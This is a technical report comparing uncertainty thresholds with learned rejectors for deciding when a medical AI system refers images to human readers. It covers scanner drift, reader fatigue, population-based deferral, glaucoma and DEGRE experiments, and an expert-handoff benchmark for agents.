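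Aligning the scores works only if the mix of patients stays the same. Imagine a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients are sick and a perfect model refers exactly those 100. Then the number of sick patients rises to 200 of every 1,000. The scanner hasn't changed, so the old threshold would correctly refer all 200. But the alignment lowers the extra high scores as if a scanner fault had caused them, so the system refers only 100 patients and clears the other 100 sick patients without a human reading their scans.

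According to the survey, the same comparison of distributions can detect only changes in how common the disease is, so a hospital would also need other checks. The shape of the scores alone can't show whether the machine or the patients changed, but the timing of the change can help. In Grampian, callback rates jumped at four machines on four different dates, each matching a software update, and the local population is unlikely to have become sicker on exactly those dates.

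Using callback rates to reset the threshold has the same weakness. In the London study, cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset than before it. A service that resets its threshold to restore last year's callback rate after a real rise in disease will miss the additional cancers.

### What a hospital needs for a reset

Resetting a threshold mainly requires recent cases with established diagnoses. The London services had 73 screen-detected cancers in 9,266 examinations. At this rate, collecting the 299 cancers needed to show that a system misses at most 1% of them would take about 38,000 examinations, four times as many as the two services contributed in about two months. At the time of the reset, they had probably seen fewer than 30 cancers, too few to estimate the miss rate with much precision.

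Some cancers missed at screening take years to appear. British women attend screening every three years, and Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers the original screening had missed. A hospital can use callback rates to reset its threshold early, but it should treat that setting as provisional. In the meantime, the safest course is to send every examination from the new machine to a reader and store the model's scores. This temporarily increases the readers' workload, but it gives the hospital the cases it needs to set the threshold.

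Each threshold also needs its own cases. After the software update in Grampian, the researchers had so few cancer cases from the new version that they had to add 35 more from one machine to make the threshold stable. A network with three machine types and two software versions might need six thresholds, and those for the rarest combinations would be the least reliable. Only a hospital with uniform equipment could therefore reset a single number.

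Someone has to be responsible for resetting the threshold. In Grampian, the manufacturer calculated the thresholds from cases that the researchers provided. The researchers considered letting each centre adjust its own threshold, but thought many would lack the data or expertise, so they suggested a national framework instead. A change outside the range that the manufacturer agreed in advance may also need regulatory approval.

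The owner needs to know when to act, and some triggers are events that a hospital can record:

- a new mammography machine, or new software on an old one
- a change in how the machine processes images
- a new version of the AI model, since manufacturers update theirs regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*

Changes in image settings are easy to overlook because the pictures may look the same to a radiologist. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, looked for differences in these settings across many machines in the United Kingdom, using images of a phantom, a test object that staff photograph during routine quality checks. A hospital that compares the settings on its phantom images from month to month could catch a change without waiting for the callback rate to move.

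Other changes show up only in the statistics, which are noisy. Suppose one machine handles 300 examinations a month and the system normally refers 10% of them. Chance alone can move the monthly rate by about 3.4 points in either direction, so the rise to 24% or more seen in Grampian would be obvious in the first month, but a rise to 12% would not. An alarm set to sound at every 2-point change would therefore be triggered mostly by chance. Measuring the rate to within 1 point takes about 3,500 examinations, or nearly a year's worth. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week and concluded that drift is hard to detect in a population with so few cancers.

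### Thresholds that update themselves

A system could adjust its uncertainty after every expert answer instead of waiting for a trigger. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for robots that learn by copying a person. The robot predicts its next movement with an uncertainty interval around it, and asks the person what to do if the interval is wider than a fixed limit τ.

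The width of the interval depends on a number q, which changes whenever the person gives an answer:

new q = q + (γ / p) × (miss − α)

"Miss" is 1 if the person's movement fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the acceptable share of misses, γ scales each adjustment, and p is the chance of getting an answer at that moment. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 1, a miss raises q by 0.009 and a hit lowers it by 0.001. One miss offsets nine hits, so q settles where about one answer in ten is a miss. If the person answers only a fifth of the time (p = 0.2), each adjustment is five times as large to make up for the missing answers.

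Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on how far the long-run share of misses can be from α, averaged over which answers happen to arrive. For a constant γ and a constant p, the limit is

(B + γ / p) / (γ × T)

where B is the largest possible prediction error and T is the number of steps. With B = 1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the limit is 2.5 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 25 points after 100. The guarantee needs no assumption about what changed or how, but it says little about the first weeks after a change, when a hospital needs it most.

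In a simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and the person changed the goal partway through. With the new method, the share of time the person spent giving instructions rose at once from about 20% to about 60%. With an older method, based on disagreement among an ensemble of networks, it stayed close to 30%. After the change, the new method's intervals missed at most 40% of the person's movements, while the older method's intervals at first missed all of them.

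A person with a new goal is like a radiologist who starts applying different criteria. Zhao and colleagues also tested a change more like a new scanner by starting the robot from an unfamiliar position, and their method did about as well as older ones. The evidence that self-updating uncertainty helps is therefore stronger for changes in the expert than for changes in the equipment.

Zhao and colleagues' self-updating method adjusts q, but they also had to set a threshold, τ, by hand. They looked for a value at which the robot asked some questions, but not too many, before the person changed anything. At τ = 0.03, it asked for help 70% to 80% of the time before any change. The method was fairly robust between 0.03 and 0.15, but at 0.18 or above it sometimes failed to flag high uncertainty, and the robot then learned only when the person stepped in unasked.

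Hospitals would face the same problem, since a threshold that refers too few cases also cuts off the answers that could show it to be wrong. A hospital could avoid this by sending readers a random share of the unreferred cases, and that share plays the role of p in the formula. But a radiologist can be wrong, unlike the robot's instructor, who is right by definition. A system that learns from readers' answers will become more confident wherever it agrees with them, including on cancers that both miss.

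### One adjustable cut-off is not unique to uncertainty

Learned rejectors usually make the referral rate easy to change, which is also part of the case for threshold rules. With the post-hoc rejector of Jitkrittum and colleagues, raising the cost c lowers the referral rate without retraining. A hospital can adjust even the joint method by having the system refer a case only when the "refer" output exceeds the largest diagnosis output by a chosen margin.

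If a clinic had 1,000 examinations last month and can read 150 a month, it can set the cut-off at the 150th-highest score. The same method works for an uncertainty score, a cancer risk or a rejector's output, and it needs no diagnoses.

A scanner shift can also affect a learned rejector. Suppose a rejector takes only the model's logit as input and has learned to refer cases with logits between −1.2 and 1.2. After the new scanner adds 0.5 to every logit, the rejector makes the same mistakes as the uncertainty threshold, and subtracting 0.5 from the logits fixes both. If the rejector also takes the image as input, correcting the logits may not be enough, because the new scanner can also change how the rejector responds to the image.

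The two methods differ more in the data they need when the ranking fails, because the hospital then has to retrain a model on images from the new machine. With an uncertainty threshold, it retrains the diagnostic model, which requires correct diagnoses for those images. Retraining a reader-aware rejector requires those diagnoses and new answers from readers on the same images.

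## Whether learned rejectors depend on the readers they were trained with

A reader-aware rejector can go out of date even if the scanner and the patients stay the same, because radiologists join and leave, get tired, and may read differently once a model handles the easy cases. How much this matters depends on how the rejector incorporates the readers' answers.

### How the reader enters the loss

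In the joint method of Mozannar and Sontag, the reader's answers affect training only through the second term of the loss, −[reader was right] × log p(refer). When the reader was right, the bracket is 1 and training raises the "refer" output. When the reader was wrong, the bracket is 0 and only the ordinary classification loss remains. That loss raises the output for the correct answer, which lowers "refer" because all the outputs sum to one. The bracket depends only on whether the reader was right, so a missed cancer and a false alarm have the same effect. If it were the same constant for every image, the reader's particular strengths would have no effect, and the method would become ordinary rejection learning with a fixed penalty.

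Suppose the reader is right on a certain kind of image with probability h. Averaged over many such images, the loss is smallest when

p(refer) = h / (1 + h)

p(answer k) = (chance that k is correct) / (1 + h)

The denominators are the same, so comparing the "refer" output with the largest of the others is the same as comparing h with the model's own chance of being right. This is the best possible rule when referrals carry no penalty, but h is the accuracy of whoever supplied the training answers. The network stores h in its weights and receives no information about who is on duty.

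The two cases from the start of this report show the consequence. The first reader was better than the model on case A and worse on case B, while the second was better on both, especially on B. A rejector trained on the first reader's answers refers A (0.487 for "refer" against 0.410 for the best answer) and keeps B (0.394 against 0.424). A threshold that refers one of the two cases always refers B. If A and B are equally common, the average accuracy is:

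| Rule | First reader on duty | Second reader on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Rejector trained on the first reader, refers A | 0.825 | 0.80 |
| Threshold, refers B | 0.725 | 0.85 |

The rejector is 10 points better than the threshold with the reader it knows and 5 points worse with the one it doesn't.

Joint training can make the diagnostic model depend on the reader as well. Mozannar and Sontag add a weight, α, to the classification loss for images the reader got right. Setting α = 1 leaves the loss unchanged, while at α = 0 the model learns to diagnose only the images the reader got wrong. In 200 trials on artificial data with very simple models, α = 0 made the whole system 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training the model and the rejector separately. But if that reader leaves, the hospital has a model that never learned to diagnose the cases the reader used to handle. A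 post-hoc rejector avoids this problem because it leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, so only the rejector needs replacing.

### What can change

The biggest change is a new reader. A locum from a neighbouring hospital may be strong where the regular radiologist is weak, as in the table. A known reader's performance can also change over a day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

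The AI system may also change its readers. A radiologist who used to see every image now sees only the referred ones. Part of the effect on accuracy is just a different mix of cases. Suppose a reader is right on 95% of clear images and 75% of blurred ones. If 80% of images are clear, the reader's average is 91%. If the model keeps most of the clear ones, so that only 20% of referred images are clear, the average falls to 79%, although the reader is as good as before. A rejector that learned the two accuracies separately is still correct. A hospital that set its threshold using the 91% figure now refers too many cases, so this shift harms the threshold rule more.

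The reader's behaviour may change too. Someone who knows that every image in the queue is difficult may read more slowly, call more images diseased or tire sooner. Records from before the system was installed would then no longer match the reader's performance on each kind of image. None of the experiments below test this. Mou and colleagues come closest, but in their experiments the reader's accuracy depends only on the case's position in the sequence. They point out that real fatigue may depend on how hard the cases are, and that people who judge one case after another are prone to biases such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one answer makes the other more likely.

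### Readers the rejector has never met

A rejector can be trained to adapt to the current reader. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains one on many readers and gives it, along with each image, a small "context set" of cases that the current reader has already answered. A second network condenses this set into a description of the reader, and the "refer" output depends on both the image and the description. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current image. For radiology, the paper suggests that a doctor could read a few old cases as a warm-up before a shift.

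A small simulation compared a rejector trained on the average reader with one that adapts to each reader. The images form three clusters, and the model can separate the classes in two of them but can only guess in the third. Three artificial readers are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. The rejector trained on the average reader drew the same boundary for all three, so it referred too much to the worst and too little to the best. The adaptive rejector referred nothing to the worst reader and the whole third cluster to the best. A threshold would presumably refer the third cluster to every reader, which is ideal with the best reader but far less accurate than the model's guessing with the worst.

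The larger tests used everyday photographs, traffic signs and images of skin lesions. The readers were again artificial, and each was always right on a few randomly chosen classes and right with probability p on the rest. The researchers trained with ten readers, then replaced five of them with new ones for the test. The context sets held 50 answered images for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. The adaptive rejectors beat the average-reader rejector by the widest margin when p was 0.1 and the readers had very different strengths. The gap closed as p approached 0.95 and the readers became alike.

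The advantage was less reliable when the share of referred cases was capped, as it is in any clinic with limited reading time. For traffic signs and skin lesions, the version with the second network kept its lead under a cap only when the readers differed most. Radiologists at one hospital have similar training, so they are probably closer to the readers who differed least.

Tailor and colleagues also tested the system with a reader who had no context set, and it kept nearly 99% of cases for the model. They call this safe, since the system knows nothing about the reader. In a hospital it could be unsafe, because a missing file for a new radiologist would remove almost all human review. A threshold refers the same cases to a new reader as to everyone else.

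### How many answers from each reader

The context sets are small, but Tailor and colleagues' method also needs the readers it learns from to label the training images, which is expensive. Mozannar and Sontag had earlier tried to reduce the human labelling needed. They took a simulated typical annotator's answers to 5,000 photographs, trained a network to predict where that annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the answers for 50,000 more. The system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the annotator alone and 95.1% for a method that estimated the model's and the annotator's confidence separately.

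Their theory explains why even 5,000 answers may be too few. It bounds the gap between a learned rejector and the best one of its type, and one term in the bound depends on half the number of training cases that the reader gets wrong. For a reader who errs on 5% of 5,000 cases, that term behaves as if there were only 125 examples. Good readers are therefore the hardest to learn from, because their mistakes distinguish them from one another.

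Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduce the number of reader answers needed much further. They use a few answers from each of ten readers to train one shared network, which predicts whether a given reader will be right on a given image. Its predictions serve as artificial answers for the other images, and a rejector like that of Tailor and colleagues learns from them. The method still needs the correct diagnosis for every training image. The researchers tried as few as 20 answers per reader, and with about 50 the system closed most of the gap to one trained on complete answers. Half of the readers in the test were new to the system.

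The artificial readers made this easier than it would be in a hospital. In the main test on CIFAR-10, each reader was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, so one answer per class is enough to identify the two. A real radiologist might be right on 90% of one kind of image and 80% of another, and you would need about 200 answers on each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clean initial set, in which each reader is consistently right or wrong on a given type of image.

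They also varied how many classes the readers knew. The model alone, which they deliberately kept weak, was right on 76.3% of the photographs. The table gives the change in percentage points when the system could refer:

| Classes each reader knew, out of 10 | Rejector that adapts to the reader | Rejector trained on the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6 | −11.8 |
| 5 | +4.9 | −3.8 |
| 8 | +12.7 | +9.3 |

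With the weakest readers, who were right about 20% of the time, all four methods in the comparison did worse than the model alone, although a simpler version of the adaptive rejector lost only 0.9 points. A hospital that had measured the readers' accuracy and used a threshold would have set it to refer nothing, matching the model alone. The learned rejectors' training data contained the same information, but they still either referred cases they should have kept or learned a worse classifier while learning to both classify and refer.

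Another way to need fewer reader answers is to use the model's uncertainty to decide whether to refer a case, and reader records only to decide who should receive it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) does this without training a rejector. It finds ambiguous images using conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of plausible answers instead of a single one, and sends each ambiguous image to the reader judged most suitable from a small set of assessment cases. On two datasets with several readers, it matched or beat learned rejectors when answers were scarce, with up to 91.3% fewer of them. The design suggests that a rule close to a threshold can make some use of readers' strengths.

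### Readers who get tired

Mou and colleagues provide the most direct test of a reader whose performance changes over time. They compare an ordinary joint rejector, which ignores time, with two that account for it. One has a separate "refer" output for each position in the sequence, so it can learn, for example, that a reader gets worse after the thirtieth image. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and also receives the outcome of the last referred case.

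For CIFAR-10, the researchers took accuracy curves from three people who had labelled 200 photographs each and created artificial readers that followed these curves. They then replayed the three people's real answers as a check. The table compares the time-blind rejector with the first of the two time-aware ones:

| System accuracy | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
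| Simulated reader, time-blind | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Simulated reader, time-aware | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Real answers, time-blind | 87.7% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Real answers, time-aware | 92.2% | 90.7% | 95.6% |

With the real answers, the gain was clear for annotator 454, borderline for 1004 and indistinguishable from zero for 54. The replay roughly agrees with the simulation, which is useful because real people find some images harder than others and the simulated readers do not.

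The three annotators are not typical, though. The researchers chose them from the only 18 people, out of 2,571 in the dataset, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session. Annotator 454, who produced the largest gain, was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. This person also passed only six of ten attention checks, fewer than the dataset's creators required, and probably stopped trying, which is a different problem from a radiologist's fatigue.

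The medical test used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays, and simulated the readers instead of using radiologists' answers. The average AUC over 14 findings rose from 0.792 with the time-blind rejector to 0.837 with the time-aware one, and from 0.774 to 0.807 with a reader modelled on an emergency department. The researchers took the shape of the drift in reader accuracy from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each preliminary report matched the final version after a senior colleague's review. They scaled this curve to the range of accuracy measured for three individual radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%, but the drift was then too small to change the referral decisions over the week. They therefore amplified it until the reader's accuracy swung between 50% and 100%, and describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists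 perform.

The rise from 0.792 to 0.837 shows that a time-aware rejector can follow a reader who varies enormously, but the researchers say that a realistic version of the same drift would have made little difference. The 11-point drop in the mammography workshop suggests that some real variation is larger, but none of these experiments used such readings in a referral system.

### What a threshold would have done

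Tailor, Ramgolam and Mou and their colleagues compare their methods with rejectors that model an average or unchanging reader, and in some tests with the model or the reader alone, but not with a plain threshold on the model's uncertainty. Their results therefore show that a learned rejector can do badly with a reader it wasn't trained for, but not that a threshold would have done better.

The simulated reader in Mou and colleagues' tests is equally accurate on every image at a given moment. As the first section of this report explained, a threshold then ranks the cases correctly, and only its position has to change with the reader's accuracy. The best possible rule for their simulation is therefore a threshold that becomes stricter or laxer during the session. A rejector that ignores time but has perfect estimates would behave like a threshold fixed at the reader's average accuracy. So the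 3.4-point gap between the two rejectors for annotator 454 is a rough guide to how much a fixed threshold would lose with the same reader, though the experiments didn't measure this.

An uncertainty threshold ranks cases without using information about readers, so it cannot overfit to one person's strengths, and its ranking gets no worse when a new colleague has different strengths. But whoever set the threshold had some reader in mind, and it may no longer suit that reader if their accuracy changes. For example, a threshold might refer every image on which the model's chance of error is above 0.15. If the reader's accuracy falls to 70% late in the day, the threshold will still refer images on which the model is right 80% of the time, and its log will show nothing unusual.

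A hospital can correct for this without training anything, by using a different cut-off for each reader or each part of the day. It needs to estimate only each reader's average accuracy, and about 140 answered cases are enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within 5 points. The rule then depends slightly on the reader, and each new cut-off needs validating like any other. It also can't account for a reader who is good at some kinds of image and poor at others.

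### Feedback arrives only on referred cases

An uncertainty threshold or a learned rejector can adapt to a reader only with information about the reader's performance, and a working system receives the reader's answers only on the cases it refers. In training, the recurrent rejector of Mou and colleagues learns from the reader's result on every image. In use, it receives the reader's result on the previous case only if it referred that case. Otherwise, it reuses the last result it received.

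A rejector that stops referring cases after a reader's bad afternoon gets no more answers from that reader, so it can't detect when the reader recovers. Mou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest occasionally referring a case just to gather feedback. A fixed threshold avoids the problem because it keeps referring cases however the reader performs. But the reader then sees only images on which the model was unsure, so the answers are weak evidence of how the reader would do on the rest.

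Feedback contributed little in the experiments. Withholding it lowered the recurrent rejector's accuracy by at most 0.36 points, out of a gain of up to 3.3. Almost all of the gain came from the timetable the rejector had learned in training. Late feedback was also worse than wrong feedback. For annotator 454, reporting results only every ten images cut the benefit of feedback from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of the results at random cut it to 0.27. This sensitivity to delay is a problem in medicine, where the correct diagnosis may take weeks or years to arrive.

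A time-aware rejector depends more on its original reader in one respect, because it learns how that reader's accuracy changes during a session as well as the reader's strengths. When the researchers made annotator 1004 15 points less accurate than usual for five images, the recurrent rejector's lead over the time-blind one shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7. When they extended the session ten images beyond the length used in training and made annotator 54 ten points less accurate than before, the recurrent rejector did 1.6 points worse than the time-blind one. A simpler time-aware rejector, with a separate output for each position in the session, stayed ahead of the time-blind one in all these tests, though sometimes by as little as 0.2 points.

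Feedback is slow to reveal a tired reader because a hospital needs about 85 referred cases with established diagnoses to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in one reader's accuracy from 90% to 80%. A slump that lasts one afternoon would be over before anyone could detect it this way, but a decline lasting several months would show up, provided the hospital records who read each case.

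## Whether learned rejectors fail first on unfamiliar inputs

The reader advantage depends on both the reader and the model, so it can change when a new radiologist takes over or when a new camera or noisy image affects the model. Only a side-by-side test can show whether threshold rules or learned rejectors degrade first on unfamiliar images, and few researchers have run one. Advocates of threshold rules expect them to cope better because a learned rejector learns when to refer cases from one collection of images and may rely on patterns that exist only there, whereas an uncertainty score isn't trained for referral. But the score still comes from a network trained on a particular collection, and that network can be confidently wrong about images from elsewhere, as Srivastava and colleagues found when they moved models from American to Indian retinal photographs.

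### Two learned methods against five uncertainty scores

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, ran the most direct test. They used 101,442 retinal photographs from a public glaucoma-detection challenge. Glaucoma gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye, and about 3% of the photographs show it. They trained on 70% of the photographs, used 20% to choose between versions of each model, and tested on the other 10%, roughly 10,100 photographs with about 300 cases of glaucoma. Every method used the same type of network.

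The first learned method, called one-stage, trains a single network with an extra "refer" output. Its loss for one image is

−α log p(correct answer) − (1 − α) log [p(correct answer) + p(refer)]

If α = 1, the second term vanishes and the network gains nothing from "refer". If α = 0, it can bring the loss to zero by referring everything. The second method, called two-stage, trains an ensemble and then a small network on top of it, which receives the ensemble's probabilities and two measures of entropy. Its loss is the one from Mozannar and Sontag's joint method, except that a constant β replaces the record of whether the reader was right:

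−log p(correct answer) − β log p(refer)

Developers choose α or β before training, so the researchers trained ten models with different constants for each learned method to cover the range of referral rates. For the uncertainty scores, they only had to move a threshold, which they did in 200 steps.

One of the five scores was softmax confidence. Each of the other four was the variance of ten predictions for the same image, produced by an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian neural network or SWAG. SWAG averages a network's weights over successive training steps, fits a bell curve around the average and draws new networks from that curve.

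The researchers judged each rule by the model's balanced accuracy on the images the rule kept. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on glaucoma images and the accuracy on healthy ones. A model that calls every eye healthy would have an ordinary accuracy of 97% on these photographs but a balanced accuracy of 50%. If a rule refers the right images, balanced accuracy on the rest should rise with the referral rate.

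On unaltered photographs, both learned methods first referred images that the model would have got wrong, but balanced accuracy started to fall at a referral rate of about 15% for one method and 40% for the other. The referral rate was also very sensitive to α and β, and the researchers struggled to find values that gave high rates. The two-stage method referred mostly images with glaucoma, regardless of how well the model did on them. With softmax confidence, SWAG and the Bayesian network, balanced accuracy rose with the referral rate, as it should.

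The researchers then added blur or random noise to the test images, each at five strengths. Blur made little difference to most methods, but noise reduced their performance more. On noisy images, the two-stage method's balanced accuracy fell with every increase in the referral rate, so it was consistently referring images that the model would have got right. Lowering α in the one-stage method should increase referrals, but on altered images it sometimes reduced them. SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved with referral on the noisy images.

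### Where the thresholds failed too

The other uncertainty scores failed under noise, including softmax confidence, which is the simplest and needs the least computation. Monte Carlo dropout failed even on unaltered photographs, where balanced accuracy fell steadily as the system referred more images. Without referral, the same model tied for the highest balanced accuracy of all seven methods, at 0.766, so it classified well despite its poor uncertainty score. The score may have been poor partly because dropout acted only on the last layer, so the model's ten predictions shared almost the whole network.

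The Bayesian network ranked images well, but its scores were so small that the researchers would have needed threshold steps in the fourth or fifth decimal place to separate them. With several of the scores, a small change in the threshold could also refer every image.

A hospital can avoid part of this problem by setting its threshold by the rank of the scores rather than their size. The random variation between runs is harder to remove. If the ten predictions follow a bell curve, the standard error of their variance is √(2/9), or about 47%, of the true variance. When most scores are close together, many images could cross the threshold from one run to the next.

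SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian network all approximate a probability distribution over the network's weights, yet one was the best of the five and another the worst. A hospital could hardly have predicted this from the theory, so it would have to test the score on its own images, as it would test a rejector.

### What the glaucoma test could not measure

The experiment included no human readers. The researchers scored only the images the system kept, and α and β were the same for every image, so the learned methods had no information about what a reader is good at. This removes the main reason to learn a rejector.

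The best possible result of training with a constant β is a threshold rule. The constant replaces the reader's accuracy in the joint method, so the system refers an image exactly when the model's chance of being right is below β. The one-stage loss also leads to a threshold on the chance of error, about 10% when α = 0.1. Both learned methods and the uncertainty scores therefore approximate the same rule, and the experiment shows which came closer to it.

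This may also explain why the referral rate was so sensitive to β. If the model is about equally confident on most images, a small change in β moves many of them across the boundary at once, just as a small change in a threshold does. Changing β requires more training and moving a threshold doesn't, but this difference is smaller than the experiment suggests, because a developer can also adjust the margin for "refer" without retraining. Wundram and Baumgartner did not try this.

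They regard the two-stage method's preference for glaucoma images as a shortcut, meaning the rejector learned a crude cue instead of learning when the model errs. But the cue did help predict errors. Without referral, the two-stage model was wrong on 56% of glaucoma images and 2% of healthy ones, so the 3% of photographs that showed glaucoma accounted for nearly half of its errors. Balanced accuracy can also fall when referral is useful. Suppose a model is right on 150 of 300 glaucoma images, and a rule refers 250 of them, including 120 that the model got wrong. Accuracy on the remaining 50 is 40%, down from 50% on all 300, but the number of glaucoma cases that the model misses and no human reads has fallen from 150 to 30.

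Balanced accuracy might understate how useful a clinic would find the learned method's preference for referring glaucoma images. The rule in the Swedish MASAI trial likewise gave extra readings to the examinations with the highest risk. But the learned method also did badly at separating right answers from wrong ones under noise.

Wundram and Baumgartner also argue that uncertainty scores can't learn shortcuts, because the model isn't trained on how developers will use its uncertainty. This rules out shortcuts in the referral decision but not in the diagnosis, as the chest tube example showed.

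The noise and blur results also don't show whether a hospital would have to reset its threshold for altered images. The researchers moved the threshold through its whole range on these images, which tests how well a score ranks them. They did not fix a threshold on clean images and then check how many noisy ones it referred.

The study's closest test to a real change of equipment used photographs from another public collection, Chákṣu, taken with a camera not used for the original images, and every model failed on them.

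| Method | AUC, original images | Glaucoma detected, original images | AUC, new camera | Glaucoma detected, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.81 | 53% | 0.41 | 4% |
| Ensemble | 0.85 | 49% | 0.53 | 4% |
| SWAG | 0.84 | 71% | 0.58 | 71% |
| Bayesian network | 0.80 | 39% | 0.61 | 17% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.83 | 65% | 0.58 | 29% |
| One-stage learned | 0.84 | 64% | 0.57 | 58% |
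| Two-stage learned | 0.82 | 44% | 0.57 | 0% |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. SWAG detected 71% of the glaucoma images, but only because it classified most eyes as diseased, including 79% of the healthy ones. The detection rates are all multiples of 1/24, so there may have been only 24 glaucoma images. If so, none of these AUCs differs reliably from 0.5.

Because the diagnoses were useless, the researchers did not test referral on these photographs. But this is when a hospital would most need a referral rule to work. A good rule would send nearly every photograph from the new camera to a reader, so it would have been useful to measure the share that each method referred at the setting chosen on the original images. Without that measurement, the experiment can't show which rule is safer after a change of camera. The researchers also note that they tested only two learned methods and one main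 dataset.

### When the mix of cases changes

Jitkrittum and colleagues found an advantage for a learned rejector under a different kind of shift. They used small photographs in 100 classes and two networks, a small one that decides first and a larger one that receives the referred cases. In training, common classes had 500 photographs each and rare classes had 50. In the test, all classes were equally common. When 25 classes were common, the 75 rare ones made up 23% of the training photographs and 75% of the test photographs.

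With no shift, the learned post-hoc rejector performed little or no better than a threshold on the first network's confidence. With 25 or 50 common classes, it performed clearly better. The larger network performed better on the rare classes, and the rejector learned to refer photographs from those classes to it.

A model's confidence can mislead when a disease is more common in the clinic than in the training data. Suppose a model trained where 5% of patients have a disease estimates from an image that a patient has a 20% chance of having it. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same image would imply a chance of about 54%. The model still calls the patient healthy with 80% confidence, so a threshold that refers only cases below 75% confidence would leave the decision to the model.

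A hospital can correct this by resetting its cut-offs when there are only two possible answers, but with 100 classes, each class needs its own correction, which a single confidence threshold can't provide. The rejector has a better chance of making these corrections because its inputs include the class the first network chose, the ten highest probabilities and their entropy. It can therefore treat 60% confidence in one class differently from 60% in another.

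This result is consistent with the glaucoma test. Jitkrittum and colleagues changed only the class frequencies, so each test photograph still looked like the training photographs, whereas noise changes the images themselves. They leave inputs unlike the training data to future work.

The evidence is also weaker for hospitals than it looks, because the second decider was a network, not a person, and a radiologist's errors may be harder to predict from the first model's output. The researchers also trained the rejector on 5,000 held-out photographs without stating how common each class was among them. If all classes were equally common, as in the test, the rejector had already trained on the new mix of classes, and the threshold's disadvantage is less surprising.

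The same kind of rejector could also fail without any shift. In another experiment, the first network recognised 1,000 kinds of object, and the second had trained on every dog photograph but only 8% of the others. The rejector fitted its training photographs far better than new ones. It had about 65,800 weights and 10 training photographs per class (10,000 in total), compared with about 8,200 weights and 50 photographs per class in the 100-class experiments.

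The researchers had already tried to prevent overfitting by keeping the network small and penalising large weights. They attribute the failure to the second network, which had learned enough about other objects that its advantage over the first was hard to predict. A hospital could face the same difficulty with a radiologist whose advantage over the model is small and spread across many tasks.

### A learned gate on top of an ensemble

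*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also supports learned rejectors. They train an ensemble of three or five networks to read medical scans, and then a small network, the gate, to predict whether the ensemble is wrong. The gate learns from held-out images with known diagnoses and needs no records of human readers' answers. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the system refers an image when that number exceeds a cut-off, so changing the referral rate requires no retraining.

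The researchers measured the error rate among kept images at every coverage and averaged the results into one figure, AURC, where lower is better. Across twelve collections of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, they report an average AURC reduction of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble that uses a confidence threshold. With five networks, AURC fell slightly on some collections, such as from 0.0009 to 0.0008 on chest X-rays, and much more on others, such as from 0.0221 to 0.0043 on scans for bleeding in the brain.

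The large gains are hard to explain. The gate receives two inputs, called confidence and disagreement, but "disagreement" is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, so it doesn't measure how much the networks differ. When there are only two possible answers, the highest probability determines the entropy, and the gate receives the same information twice. It can then beat a confidence threshold only by referring some images ahead of others on which the ensemble is less confident, which would help only if the ensemble's accuracy did not rise with its confidence. Detecting bleeding is normally a yes-or-no task, yet the gains there are among the largest.

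Some of the tests are also very small. The percentages for one set of head scans imply 30 test images. With five networks, the confidence threshold referred five images and the gate referred two, and each left two errors among the rest. On the other set of brain scans, the threshold caught eight of the model's failures with 15 referrals, and the gate caught nine with 24. The advantage looks much smaller in these counts than in the AURC figures.

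DEGRE also describes no experiment in which the gate is trained on images from one source and tested on images from another. The researchers sort the referred images into failures, ambiguous cases and out-of-distribution cases, and argue that the gate handles all three. But they acknowledge that a distribution shift can harm the results and that the gate depends on the quality of its training images. The paper is therefore evidence that learning can improve referral on familiar data, but it doesn't show whether the gate would fail on unfamiliar images before a threshold does.

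### Agents that hand control to an expert

Unfamiliar inputs are a larger part of the problem for agents that act step by step, such as game players and robots. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for studying when such an agent, the novice, should hand control to an expert. The novice trains on one set of tasks and is then tested on harder or different ones. At each step, a rule determines whether the novice or the expert acts, and control can pass back to the novice. Each call to the expert carries a penalty equal to a fixed share of the average reward per step, and the paper repeats each test with several penalty sizes.

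The expert is available only in the final test, so no method can learn from the expert's past behaviour. To choose settings such as thresholds, the researchers simulated the situation on the training tasks. They let the novice play the expert and gave the novice's role to a deliberately undertrained copy. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, which included grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks:

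| Kind of method | Number | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the novice's output | 5 | Calls the expert when a confidence score, such as the highest probability, is low |
| Threshold on a novelty score | 7 | Calls the expert when a trained detector, Deep SVDD, finds the situation unlike the training data |
| Learned rule with privileged access | 7 | Trains a network on the test tasks themselves, with the expert present |
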